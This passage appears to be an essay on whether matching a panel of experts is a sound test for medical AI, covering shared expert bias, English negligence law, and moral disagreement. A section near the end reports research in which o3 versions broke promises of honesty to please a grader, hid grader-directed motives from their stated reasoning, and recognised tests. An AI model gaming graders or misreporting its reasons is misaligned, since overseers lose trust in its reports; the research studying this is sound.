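When most of a panel shares a bias, these methods can penalise the member who does not. Suppose five doctors examine 1,000 scans, of which 850 are healthy, 100 show obvious disease, and 50 show subtle disease that only one of the doctors has learned to recognise. All five read the other 950 scans correctly. A majority vote would label the 50 subtle cases healthy. A latent-truth model would probably do the same, and would estimate the specialist's specificity as 850/900, or 94%, because it would count the 50 correct detections as false alarms. The other four doctors would appear perfect, although they missed a third of the diseased scans. A machine that had learned to recognise the subtle cases would be penalised in the same way as the specialist.

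Piert and colleagues' study shows that minority opinions can contain real information. Besides the two specialists' outlines, it used a third that software drew from a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. The three outlines often covered different parts of the tumour. The specialists' outlines missed 79% and 80% of its volume and the PET outline missed 58%, but all three combined missed only 42%. A majority vote would have discarded any tissue that only one outline included.

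Accepting every such mark would also be a mistake, since the average volumes imply that about two fifths of the combined outline lay outside the tumour. Some of the disputed cases are therefore worth checking by biopsy or follow-up.

Many evaluations ask another doctor to settle disagreements between experts. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* recommends treating that doctor's answer as one more opinion, because a different doctor might have decided differently. The doctor may also have the same bias as the majority if they had the same training.

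### When experts barely agree

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* is mainly about why scores are a poor measure of skill when experts disagree. Its model counts the majority answer as correct and assumes that another expert would give that answer as often as the panel did. If 60% of the panel gave the majority answer, another expert's expected accuracy is 60%, and the chance of that expert getting at least 80 of 100 such cases right is only about 1 in 60,000. If 90% of the panel gave the majority answer, the chance is 99%. Coin tossing averages 50% in both situations, so the expert's expected lead over coin tossing is 10 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second.

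To test this, the researchers compared three radiologists with several AI models on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. The table shows the results for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. F1 is the Dice formula applied to the "yes" answers.

| How the five radiologists split | X-rays | F1, other radiologists | F1, Gemini 3 | Accuracy, other radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 |
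| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

An evaluator who saw only the F1 scores for the most disputed X-rays might conclude that Gemini 3 was as good as a radiologist, but it was far behind on the X-rays where the panel was unanimous. Even on the disputed X-rays, the result depends on the measure, because the radiologists still had higher accuracy.

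Some of the paper's other figures are less convincing. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 was 0.02 behind the radiologists on F1 overall, but 0.35 behind on the unanimous X-rays. Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could produce most of that gap. The gap in accuracy was 7 percentage points.

The paper also argues that when experts split 60 to 40, any classifier, human or machine, has an expected accuracy of 60%. This is true of a classifier that answers like a randomly chosen expert, but a program that had learned which answer most radiologists give could score much higher.

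The researchers recommend giving more weight to cases where experts mostly agree, which is good advice when disagreement comes from noise. This weighting doesn't protect against shared bias, because experts can all agree and still be wrong. A machine could then score well by repeating their error.

### Checks against known answers and later outcomes

To detect a shared bias, an evaluator needs information that does not come from the same experts reading the same images. A few verified cases can reveal a bias that thousands of unverified outlines could not. The estimates were too low for 19 of the 22 prostate patients. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, only about one in 2,300 studies of that size would find 19 or more underestimates.

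Verified cases show the size and direction of the error, but only for patients like those in the sample. Men who have their prostates removed may differ from men who don't. Priester and colleagues also found that the gap between scan and tissue was larger for larger tumours, so adding a fixed amount to every reading would not correct it. Evaluators can instead scan a phantom, an artificial object of known shape, or simulate an image. They then know the answer exactly, but as Warfield and colleagues note, phantoms can't reproduce the full range of real anatomy and scans.

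Later outcomes can reveal errors that matter to patients. Piert and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors treated only the visible prostate tumour and a margin of at least 5 millimetres around it. Eight months later, the cancer had returned in six of the 25 men, almost always next to the treated area. That suggests the doctors should have treated a larger area.

Outcomes take time, however, and can have several causes. A recurrence could mean that the outline was too small or that the treatment failed inside it. Doctors also rarely biopsy what they consider harmless, so some missed cancers may never be found. Successful treatment can also hide the uncertainty of a diagnosis.

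### Panels from different schools

A panel from several schools can reveal biases that a panel from one school would not. In the earlier example, two experts from the same school differ by 2.5 on average, and two from different schools differ by 4. Comparing these figures would show that training matters, but not which school is closer to the truth. It also would not reveal the 3-millilitre error that all the schools share.

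Experts from different schools may still share a bias because they depend on the same images or use the same grading system. A different kind of evidence can therefore be more useful than another expert. In Piert and colleagues' study, a PET outline drawn by software without manual adjustment missed less of the tumour than either specialist did. PET can also be biased, so a disagreement between PET and the specialists is a reason to investigate, not proof that PET is right.

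### Logical consistency

An evaluator can also prove some things about the experts from their answers alone. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree on a test can't both be completely right. If they agree completely, they could have any score from 0% to 100%.

Corrada-Emmanuel built an alarm on this idea in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). The evaluator sets a minimum accuracy, then considers every possible number of correct answers of each type. If none of these would allow all the graders to meet the minimum, at least one grader must be below it.

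In the paper's example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses and decided whether A was better, B was better, or the two were tied. GPT-4 chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The second grader, a group of researchers, chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

Suppose each grader has to be right on at least 80% of the pairs of each type. The researchers answered tie only 3 times and A only 4 times, so they meet this standard only if there are at most 3 true ties and 5 true As. That leaves at least 17 true Bs. But GPT-4 answered B only 10 times, so it could be right on at most 59% of them (10 of 17). At least one grader must therefore be below 80% on some type.

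Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would also go off with a standard of 50%, but this is inconsistent with the paper's counts. If the researchers were right every time, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of the 4 As, 10 of the 18 Bs and all 3 ties, so both graders would be above 50% on every type.

Unlike most latent-truth models, the method doesn't assume that graders make independent errors. If every case has a correct answer, a properly calculated alarm is never false. But the alarm can't identify which grader is at fault, and if some cases have no correct answer, the problem may be the test rather than a grader.

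Similar reasoning gives a minimum error for measurements. If two experts have a mean squared difference of 4, their errors are smallest when the truth is always halfway between them, which gives each a mean squared error of 1. In the example with the 3-millilitre bias, each expert's mean squared error is actually 11. The disagreement shows that there is some error, but not the much larger part that the experts share. As Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges, the alarm can't go off when all the graders give the same wrong answers.

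## Is falling inside the expert distribution a sound test of alignment?

An AI system is aligned if it does what its users and developers intend. Even if a panel of experts has none of the biases just described, a system that answers like its members could still be doing something that nobody who relies on it would want. Matching the panel therefore doesn't guarantee alignment, even though it might seem to offer a way to test for it without knowing the right answers.

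We can make the test precise by counting an answer as inside the expert distribution if at least 5% of qualified experts would give it, or one so similar that the difference doesn't matter. A system passes if its answers fall inside about as often as another expert's would. The 5% threshold is a choice, and applying it takes a large panel. If exactly 5% of experts would give an answer, a panel of four has a 19% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance requires 59 experts.

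I don't think falling inside the expert distribution is necessary or sufficient for alignment, but checking for it is a good way to choose which decisions to review.

### The case for the test

Two good oncologists may give the same patient different treatment plans, and nobody concludes that one of them is dangerous. It would be odd to fail a program for proposing either plan. Under this test, a program therefore has to meet no higher standard than a professional does.

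The test also picks out decisions worth reviewing. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them fall outside the expert distribution, along with 95 of its 950 correct answers. A reviewer who checks only those 125 cases will find an error in about one in four, compared with one in 20 for cases chosen at random. But a hospital that asked a panel about every case would hardly need the system. It would have to predict the experts' answers with another model, and its reviewers would miss errors wherever that model was wrong.

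Both arguments rest on common sense and invented numbers, not on a study. Better support comes from English courts, which have judged doctors in a similar way since 1957.

### Bolam and Bolitho

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a patient received electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or manual restraint, and the convulsions severely injured him. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use these precautions. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that the hospital was not liable because its doctors had followed one of several accepted practices. Under the rule from this case, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men".

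That body doesn't have to be a majority. *Critical care and the law* notes that a practice is not inadequate merely because few doctors follow it. *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis* (Liddell, Skopek and colleagues, 2022) says that when medical opinion is divided, the judge may not choose the side that seems more reasonable. The Bolam test is therefore close to a check of whether a decision falls inside the expert distribution.

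In 1997, the House of Lords added a condition in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. A court may reject expert opinion in the rare case where it is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis". In particular, the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. The case concerned a two-year-old who suffered catastrophic brain damage after respiratory failure led to cardiac arrest. The dispute was whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into the child's airway. The family still lost, because the judges found the opinion against intubation defensible.

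The condition mattered in a later case, *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, where screeners had reported cervical smears as negative although the slides showed abnormal cells. All five expert witnesses agreed that a competent screener would have seen that the slides were not normal, and that screeners had to pass doubtful slides to a senior colleague. Two of them still said that a competent screener could have treated the slides as harmless. Support from two of five experts would put the screeners' decision well inside the distribution, but the Court of Appeal found it negligent because the two experts' conclusion contradicted what they had already accepted.

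The court also held that the Bolam test doesn't apply to questions of fact. Expert testimony can help the judge decide what a slide showed, but the judge must make a finding even if the experts disagree. The Bolam test, with the Bolitho condition, applies only to whether a careful screener could have missed or misjudged the abnormality.

Some judges would go further. In *Muller v King's College Hospital*, a pathologist had mistaken a rare skin cancer for an ulcer caused by an injury, and an expert testified that a competent pathologist could have made the same mistake. Mr Justice Kerr thought courts should not have to defer to such testimony, because a diagnosis with no treatment decision attached "is either right or wrong". He considered himself bound by *Penney* to apply the Bolitho condition, but still found for the patient.

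Liddell and colleagues reply that diagnosis often involves judgement too. A pathologist has to weigh unusual features of the cells against the patient's history, and the risk of missing a cancer against the risk of a false alarm. They suggest that deference makes most sense when a doctor has weighed risks and benefits, whether in diagnosis or treatment. The same distinction would improve the test for AI. Agreement with some experts is a reasonable defence for a program that chose between two treatments with different risks, but a poor one for a program that missed a tumour some experts also miss.

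Courts have also stopped deferring to the medical profession on some questions. Since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, doctors have had to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if other doctors would not have disclosed it.

The legal analogy offers only limited support. A negligence court decides whether a doctor must pay for a past harm, so passing the Bolam test means only that the doctor did not fall below a minimum standard. *English law for the surgeon II* reports criticism that the test describes what doctors do rather than what they should do, and that it can legitimise marginal practices. Many people interviewed for *The frontiers of medical negligence and diagnosis* also thought the Bolam test too deferential to doctors.

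Courts apply the Bolam test to people who have already passed examinations and worked under supervision, and who each treat a limited number of patients. A program may have no similar record apart from its comparison with experts, and a hospital network can run the same program, with the same faults, on all its patients at once.

### Better answers outside the range

Berz points out that if expert custom were the only standard, doctors who introduced a better treatment would risk liability whenever a patient came to harm, while doctors who kept to the old one would be safe. The Bolitho condition reduces this problem by letting a court find that a consensus is out of date.

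AI systems make the problem more pressing. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. Within it, several simulated doctors propose diagnoses and challenge one another before settling on an answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right on 80% and physicians on 47%.

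박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, adds that the study used 304 hard cases, all from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that physicians without reference materials were right on 22%. It also relays a criticism from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals usually give cases like these to specialists or teams. The study therefore doesn't show that the system's answers would surprise the right specialist.

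Still, if the system was right on 83% of cases and a typical physician on 36%, then the system was right and that physician wrong on at least 47% of cases. Scoring the system by its agreement with these physicians would have marked it down for many correct answers.

A system that correctly disagrees with one physician may still fall inside the expert distribution, because another physician may have made the right diagnosis. If four physicians are each right 36% of the time and err independently, all four will miss the diagnosis in 17% of cases. The share is higher if some cases are hard for everyone, which seems likely. When all four miss it, the correct diagnosis falls outside the panel's range. An aligned system that is better than the panel will therefore sometimes fail the test, so passing it isn't necessary for alignment.

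Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a radiologist could face criticism for not using an AI system that is effective at finding tumours, especially if that decision fails logical analysis. Clyde & Co nevertheless expect the Bolam test to remain central.

### Can anyone recognise a better answer in advance?

A defender of the test can reply that the 83% is known only because somebody had already established the diagnoses. In ordinary use, nobody can tell an excellent answer outside the range from a bad mistake, so it may be wise to reject both.

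Whether that is wise depends on the system's record. Suppose the system disagrees with a unanimous panel on a yes-or-no question. Suppose also that unanimous panels are right 90% of the time on such questions, and that the system's errors are independent of theirs. If the system is right 95% of the time, it will be right in 68% of these disagreements. If it is right only 85% of the time, it will be right in 39% of them. These figures are hypothetical, but a hospital could estimate its own by following up past disagreements, and then judge how seriously to take an outlying answer before learning whether it is correct.

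Disagreement between AI and experts can also be useful. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic case descriptions, in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors. Groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors. Rejecting every answer that the doctors would not have given would lose this advantage.

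Experts can sometimes recognise a better answer than they would have produced themselves, as when physicians preferred an AI system's outlines of brain tumours to their colleagues'. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, tested this with whole consultations. An AI system and 17 practising audiologists (hearing specialists) interviewed the same simulated patients, and four other audiologists scored the transcripts without knowing which were the AI's. The AI system scored higher than the human it was paired with in all 58 cases, averaging 4.30 out of 5 against 2.96. Both raters judged that the patient had not received an appropriate referral in 17 of the human consultations and one of the AI's.

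However, the researchers developed the AI system by repeatedly scoring its practice consultations on the same 21 items that the raters later used, so some of its lead may come from having learned what scores well on those items. They also compared it with only one audiologist per case, which doesn't show that it did better than every audiologist would have.

The reply is therefore strongest where nobody will ever verify the answer and reviewers can't see why it might be better. In other cases, an answer outside the experts' range is a reason to investigate before acting, and rejecting it automatically risks discarding a better answer.

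### Forty defensible decisions

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide 40 disputed claims, and medical experts split evenly on whether each treatment was necessary. The system decides all 40 for the insurer. Half of the experts would defend each decision, so all 40 are well inside the expert distribution. If fair coin tosses had decided the claims, the chance of all 40 going to the insurer would have been about one in a trillion (1 in 2⁴⁰).

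The argument rests on arithmetic alone, but it is easy to overstate. Experts don't decide at random, so an even split on every case could mean that half of them always give the patient the benefit of the doubt and the other half always require proof that the treatment is needed. Every expert would then have a record of 40 to 0, and the system's record would match that of half the panel. A one-sided record therefore shows that a decision-maker is consistent, but it doesn't show corruption.

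An evaluator therefore has to ask who benefits from the pattern and whether the rule behind it could be defended in public. An insurer could publish the rule "When the evidence is balanced, pay for the treatment", but not "When the evidence is balanced, favour the company that bought the software". An evaluator could test for the second rule by keeping the medical facts the same and changing which company would pay. If the decisions change with the company's name, something other than medicine is influencing them. The test will find nothing if the system favours every insurer equally, and somebody still has to judge whether that leaning is acceptable.

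Even a defensible leaning can do harm when one system replaces many people. If the insurer had assigned each claim to a randomly chosen expert, patients would have won about 20 of the 40, but with the system they win none, even though it behaves exactly like one of the experts. The variety among experts gave patients some protection that no single expert provided, and a test that compares the system with individual experts does not measure that loss.

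If fair coin tosses decided 40 claims, the insurer would win at least 28 of them about once in every 120 attempts, so a result like that is suspicious but not conclusive. Smaller biases take more cases to detect. A system that favours the insurer 52% of the time would look impartial over 40 claims. Over 10,000 independent claims, it would give the insurer about 200 more wins than expected from a fair coin, a difference of four standard deviations.

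### Rare disasters

A program can match the experts' average agreement and still do badly on some patients, as in one of Hu and colleagues' simulations. The failures can also be much rarer and more serious than in that simulation. Suppose a program has a Dice score of 0.81 with the experts on 99% of patients but outlines the wrong organ on the other 1%, scoring 0. Its average is 0.802, so the program would pass a test of interchangeability with experts who average 0.80 with one another.

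Checking each answer against the experts' range would detect these failures if they occurred in the test. But a fair evaluator has to allow a few answers outside the range, and so could still pass the program. The standard for an occasional odd answer has to depend on how much harm that answer would do.

Rare failures may not appear in the test. If a program causes no disasters in 1,000 independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its disaster rate is still about 0.3%. At a million decisions a year, that would allow up to about 3,000 disasters a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a disaster, far more than any panel could review.

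The failures may also mostly affect one group. Suppose a program raises accuracy from 90% to 94% for most patients but lowers it to 60% for the 5% who have an unusual condition. Overall accuracy still rises to 92.3%. Berz warns about this because racial minorities and patients with rare conditions are often underrepresented in the data that developers use. She also cites research in which models built for hospitals failed to detect up to two thirds of critical injuries, and argues that good summary statistics are not evidence of safety. She also objects on principle, because a court has to consider what happened to a particular patient, and a higher average does not make up for that patient's worse care.

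Doctors also make rare, terrible mistakes, but different doctors tend to make different ones. Every copy of a program has the same fault, so if an unusual type of scanner triggers it, the same terrible mistake may happen in the same week at every hospital with that scanner.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can match the experts without using anything like their reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two well-known examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. In the other, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia on X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

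The answers are correct only as long as the coin is on the right, or the sicker patients come from the same hospital. A comparison with experts covers only the kinds of cases in the test, and two systems that give identical answers on all of them can give opposite answers on the next one. This is also true of people, but we know more about how people generalise. If a radiologist can find pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays, we can be fairly sure that she isn't relying on the hospital's label.

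The Bolitho condition suggests a remedy by requiring a decision to have a logical basis as well as supporters. Berz similarly argues that what matters is whether the clinician had reason to trust a machine's output. She wants systems to show which patient features led to a recommendation, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

A language model can easily give reasons for its answer, but they may not be the ones that produced it. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of an OpenAI model on tasks designed to reveal whether the model was trying to please its grader. The model mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some of the transcripts with such actions, its stated reasoning left out what seems to have driven its actions.

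### Learning to please the panel

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers hope the model learns to do the task well, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

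Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows its grader or OpenAI's leadership by changing what the model believed about each. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. The other read the reverse. If the first copy puts finishing the task ahead of honesty more often than the second does, the model is following the grader more than the leadership.

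The method was tested on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

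| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was very honest when it believed that honesty would score well, and dishonest when it believed the opposite. The model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, though more on some tasks than on others. Its preferences between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little, which suggests that training specifically affected its attention to the grader.

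This is limited evidence about AI systems in use, because OpenAI did not release these versions of o3 and nearly all the tasks involved programming. In the earlier version, training on either set of documents made broken promises less common, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty in general. That complicates the comparison between versions, but it can't easily explain a 78-point difference between two copies trained on mirror-image documents.

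The grader in these experiments was a program, so applying the result to a panel of experts is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. If developers train a model on a panel's approval and then test it against the same panel, a model that has learned to predict what the panel likes will score at least as well as one whose goal is to help the patient. If the panel members share a bias, the first model will score better. The two models would behave differently mainly when no panel is watching or when the panel can't recognise a bad answer, and the test provides no information about those situations.

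This problem is more serious than the others because improving the test doesn't solve it. Adding cases and experts makes it harder for a careless system to pass, but it also gives a system that aims at approval a clearer target.

### A stricter criterion

A better criterion would keep the comparison with experts and add what it lacks. No single source proposes the following version, which combines the Bolitho condition and Berz's suggestions with the remedies above:

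1. **Tests over many cases.** The system's answers fall inside the expert distribution about as often as another expert's. The evaluator also checks whom the disputed decisions favour, how bad the worst errors are, and how each group of patients fares.
2. **Absolute limits.** Some actions count as failures however many experts would take them, such as exceeding a lethal dose or deceiving a patient about a diagnosis.
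3. **Stated reasons.** The system gives reasons that withstand logical scrutiny. Its answer changes when a fact it relied on changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant fact does.
4. **A route for justified outliers.** An answer outside the distribution goes to reviewers, who may accept it if the reasons and the system's record on verified cases support it.

Berz discusses several ways to handle a disagreement between a doctor and a machine. A second doctor can consider the context, but this takes time and the second doctor may be biased too. Patients can take part in the decision, but they can't reasonably judge between two authorities they are unable to assess. For serious conditions such as cancer, she suggests automatically escalating the case to human review when the system reports low confidence or high risk. She also thinks hospitals may eventually need standing panels of doctors,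 data scientists, lawyers and ethicists.

With such a route, a system no longer fails merely for being better than the experts, as long as reviewers can verify its answers or follow its reasons. If they can do neither, they will reject some good answers. They will also tend to reject correct answers that contradict a bias they share with the panel.

The check for one-sided patterns finds only those that somebody thinks to look for. An evaluator might compare insurers with patients and never notice that the system favours one drug manufacturer. Testing for more patterns produces more false alarms, since 20 separate checks at the usual 5% level will produce one on average even if the system is impartial. The panel isn't a perfect standard of consistency either, because its majority answers to related questions can contradict one another.

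Absolute limits prevent only the disasters that somebody foresaw. They can also block the right decision in an exceptional case, so they should be few. Their great advantage is that a separate program can enforce some of them, such as a maximum dose, without relying on the AI system's judgement. Disasters that these limits don't prevent may still be too rare to show up in testing, so a hospital would have to introduce the system gradually and watch for harm.

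Checking a system's reasons helps catch crude shortcuts. Changing the hospital's label on an X-ray, for example, would expose the pneumonia program. Checking reasons is much less useful against a capable system that has learned to please its reviewers, because it can also learn which reasons they find convincing. An evaluator could try Højmark and colleagues' method, training one copy of the model to believe that the panel favours surgery and another to believe that it favours waiting, while telling each that patients want the opposite. If each copy recommends what it believes the panel favours, the model's earlier agreement with the experts is little evidence of what it would do without them. This check requires access to the model's training and depends on the model accepting the planted belief. When the researchers instead stated the grader's preference in the instructions, some models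 recognised the test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted to see.

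## Can value judgements be treated like expert readings of an image?

A radiologist's outline of a tumour can be wrong even if every colleague would draw the same one, because the tumour has a real edge. It is less obvious what could make a panel of doctors wrong about which of two patients should get a hospital's last intensive-care bed.

Suppose both patients will almost certainly die without the bed. One is 30, has a 40% chance of surviving with intensive care, and would then live about 50 more years. The other is 70, has a 60% chance, and would live about 12 more years. Choosing the older patient saves more lives on average (0.6 against 0.4), but choosing the younger one saves more years of life (20 against about 7). Doctors who accept these figures can still disagree about which matters more. Others would give the bed to whoever arrived first, or draw lots.

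### Which assumptions carry over

Any test that compares an AI system with a panel needs a way to measure how far apart two answers are, even if it only labels them "same" or "different". Latent-truth models also assume that a right answer exists, that raters tend to find it, and that their errors are independent enough to cancel out. The other methods need those assumptions too if a good score is to show that the system is right rather than just similar to the panel.

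Whether the assumptions hold for the bed depends partly on whether there are moral facts, meaning truths about what people ought to do that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

| Assumption | Outline of a tumour | The bed, if there are moral facts | The bed, if there are none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A right answer exists | Yes | Yes | Only under a rule that somebody has chosen |
| Experts tend to find it | Surgery lets pathologists check | Possibly, but nobody can check | Only under such a rule |
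| Errors cancel out | Yes, unless experts share them | Doubtful | Only for errors about the medical facts |
| Distances between answers mean something | Yes, in pixels or millimetres | Only with a theory of how bad each mistake is | Only as a description of how far people differ |

Even if one patient has the stronger claim, doctors may not know which. Follow-up shows who survived, but not whether the hospital chose the right patient. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) argues that even if one group held true moral beliefs more often than others, there would be no generally reliable way to identify that group.

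Pooling opinions helps only if people are right more often than not. If each doctor has a 40% chance of choosing the right patient and they err independently, the majority of a group of five will be right 32% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 only about 2% of the time. Their errors may not be independent if they learned their priorities from the same teachers.

Measuring the distance between value judgements is also a problem, because there is no midpoint between giving the bed to one patient and giving it to the other. A lottery is a separate position with its own defenders, though it may look like a compromise. Two doctors can also choose the same patient for different reasons, one because the patient is young and the other because the patient has small children. The distance between their answers is zero, but they may disagree about the next case.

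*From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015) discusses two philosophers who denied that moral judgements can be true or false. A. J. Ayer held that they express attitudes and don't state propositions. Bertrand Russell thought that "X is good" means something like "Would that everyone desired X!" If they were right, a latent-truth model fitted to the doctors' choices would be estimating something that does not exist, and a doctor's "reliability" would measure only how often that doctor agreed with the others.

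Some of the approach would still work if there were no moral facts. Russell accepted that once people have settled on an end, whether a practice serves it is a scientific question. If the hospital adopts the rule "save the most years of life", there is a right answer under that rule, and doctors can estimate it more or less accurately. Evaluators can also look for inconsistency, as Singer does in much of his work. For example, most people would condemn someone who let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but not someone who fails to give a similar sum to save a child abroad. Evaluators can point out this tension without relying on moral facts, though doing so doesn't show which belief to give up.

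### Are there moral experts?

Radiologists are experts on X-rays because of their training and record. It is harder to say who would be an expert on the decision about the bed. In 1940 the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about the difference, so being honest doesn't make someone an expert at anything.

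Singer replied to both in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argues that caring is enough when the only question is whether to be honest, but not when honesty conflicts with charity, as when a rich man overpays you and you could give the money to famine relief. To decide what to do then, you need to gather facts, argue carefully and guard against your own bias. Singer concludes that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has time to think, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

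Mintz-Woo makes the more modest claim that philosophers are well placed to be weak moral experts, who can work out what follows from moral positions that might be correct without knowing which of them is. A strong moral expert, by contrast, knows the correct position and can draw true conclusions from it. A weak expert could point out, for instance, that a rule of saving the most years of life would count against patients whose disabilities shorten their lives. That would help the hospital choose a rule, but it would not make the philosopher's own choice of patient evidence of which choice is correct.

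*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey of philosophers, found that most respondents believed philosophers are better at both analysing and judging moral problems. This is weak evidence that they are, since the respondents were assessing their own profession.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

The experimental evidence for moral expertise is less favourable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked professional philosophers and two other groups to judge pairs of moral puzzles. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the "switch" case, you can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the "push" case, you can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. People judge the switch case more harshly if they have just read the push case, and the philosophers' judgements shifted about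 as much as the other groups'.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate this order effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), respondents rated flipping the switch in the trolley problem 3.2 on average if they saw that case first and 4.2 if they saw it second. The study did not detect a smaller effect among philosophers, and neither familiarity with the puzzles nor a compulsory pause for reflection reduced the effect.

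Among the 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. The shift among other philosophers was smaller (42% to 52%), but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Wording had an even larger effect. Respondents chose between a programme certain to save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among the philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the question described how many people would "be saved", and 79% took it when the question described the same outcomes by how many would "die". An AI system that always took the gamble would therefore be in the minority or the majority depending on the wording. Randomising the wording would give about 56%, which does not match the philosophers' answers to either version.

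The evidence is mixed on whether the order of cases affects philosophers' endorsement of general principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers in the first experiment endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the switch case first, and 46% if they had seen it second. The later study did not reproduce this difference (59% and 62%), though few of its participants took the test under the original conditions.

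Philosophers may also have an advantage in some cases. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Describing an act as saving five swimmers rather than as killing a fisherman significantly changed laypeople's answers but not philosophers'. However, the effect on laypeople would not be significant after correcting for testing five scenarios, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant.

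These are short puzzles, and a hospital committee discussing a real patient may be more consistent. Pathologists' readings of borderline biopsies are also inconsistent, but the patient's later outcome can in principle show which reading was right. The philosophers' answers can't be checked this way, so an evaluator should at least vary the order and wording of the cases and report how much the panel's answers change.

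### Doctors, patients or the public?

If no group has proved that it judges such cases better, the hospital could draw its panel from several groups. Intensive-care doctors can estimate each patient's chance of survival, but that doesn't make them authorities on how to weigh a 40% chance of 50 more years against a 60% chance of 12. Former patients and their families know what recovery is like, and disabled people may notice when a rule treats their lives as worth less. They may also have a personal stake in the rule. Members of the public have a claim to a say because they pay for the beds and might need one, but most will have thought little about the question.

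Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, warn against treating group membership as expertise. They draw on standpoint theory, which says that people in marginalised groups can gain knowledge that others lack when they reflect together on their situation and resist unfair treatment. Belonging to the group makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and outsiders can sometimes gain the same knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups rather than only recruiting people by demographic category.

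A panel of advocates is a good way to find considerations that everyone else has missed, and to learn the reasons for a view from people who have thought about it. But advocates are not a random sample, so if 30% of the panel favours a lottery, that is weak evidence of how many disabled people do. An evaluator who wants to know how many people hold a view needs a survey.

The groups may also give quite different answers. Suppose 40% of doctors but only 3% of the public would choose the younger patient. With a 5% threshold, a system that chooses her falls within the doctors' distribution but outside the public's. Deciding which group's distribution counts is itself a value judgement.

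### Does it matter how many people hold a view?

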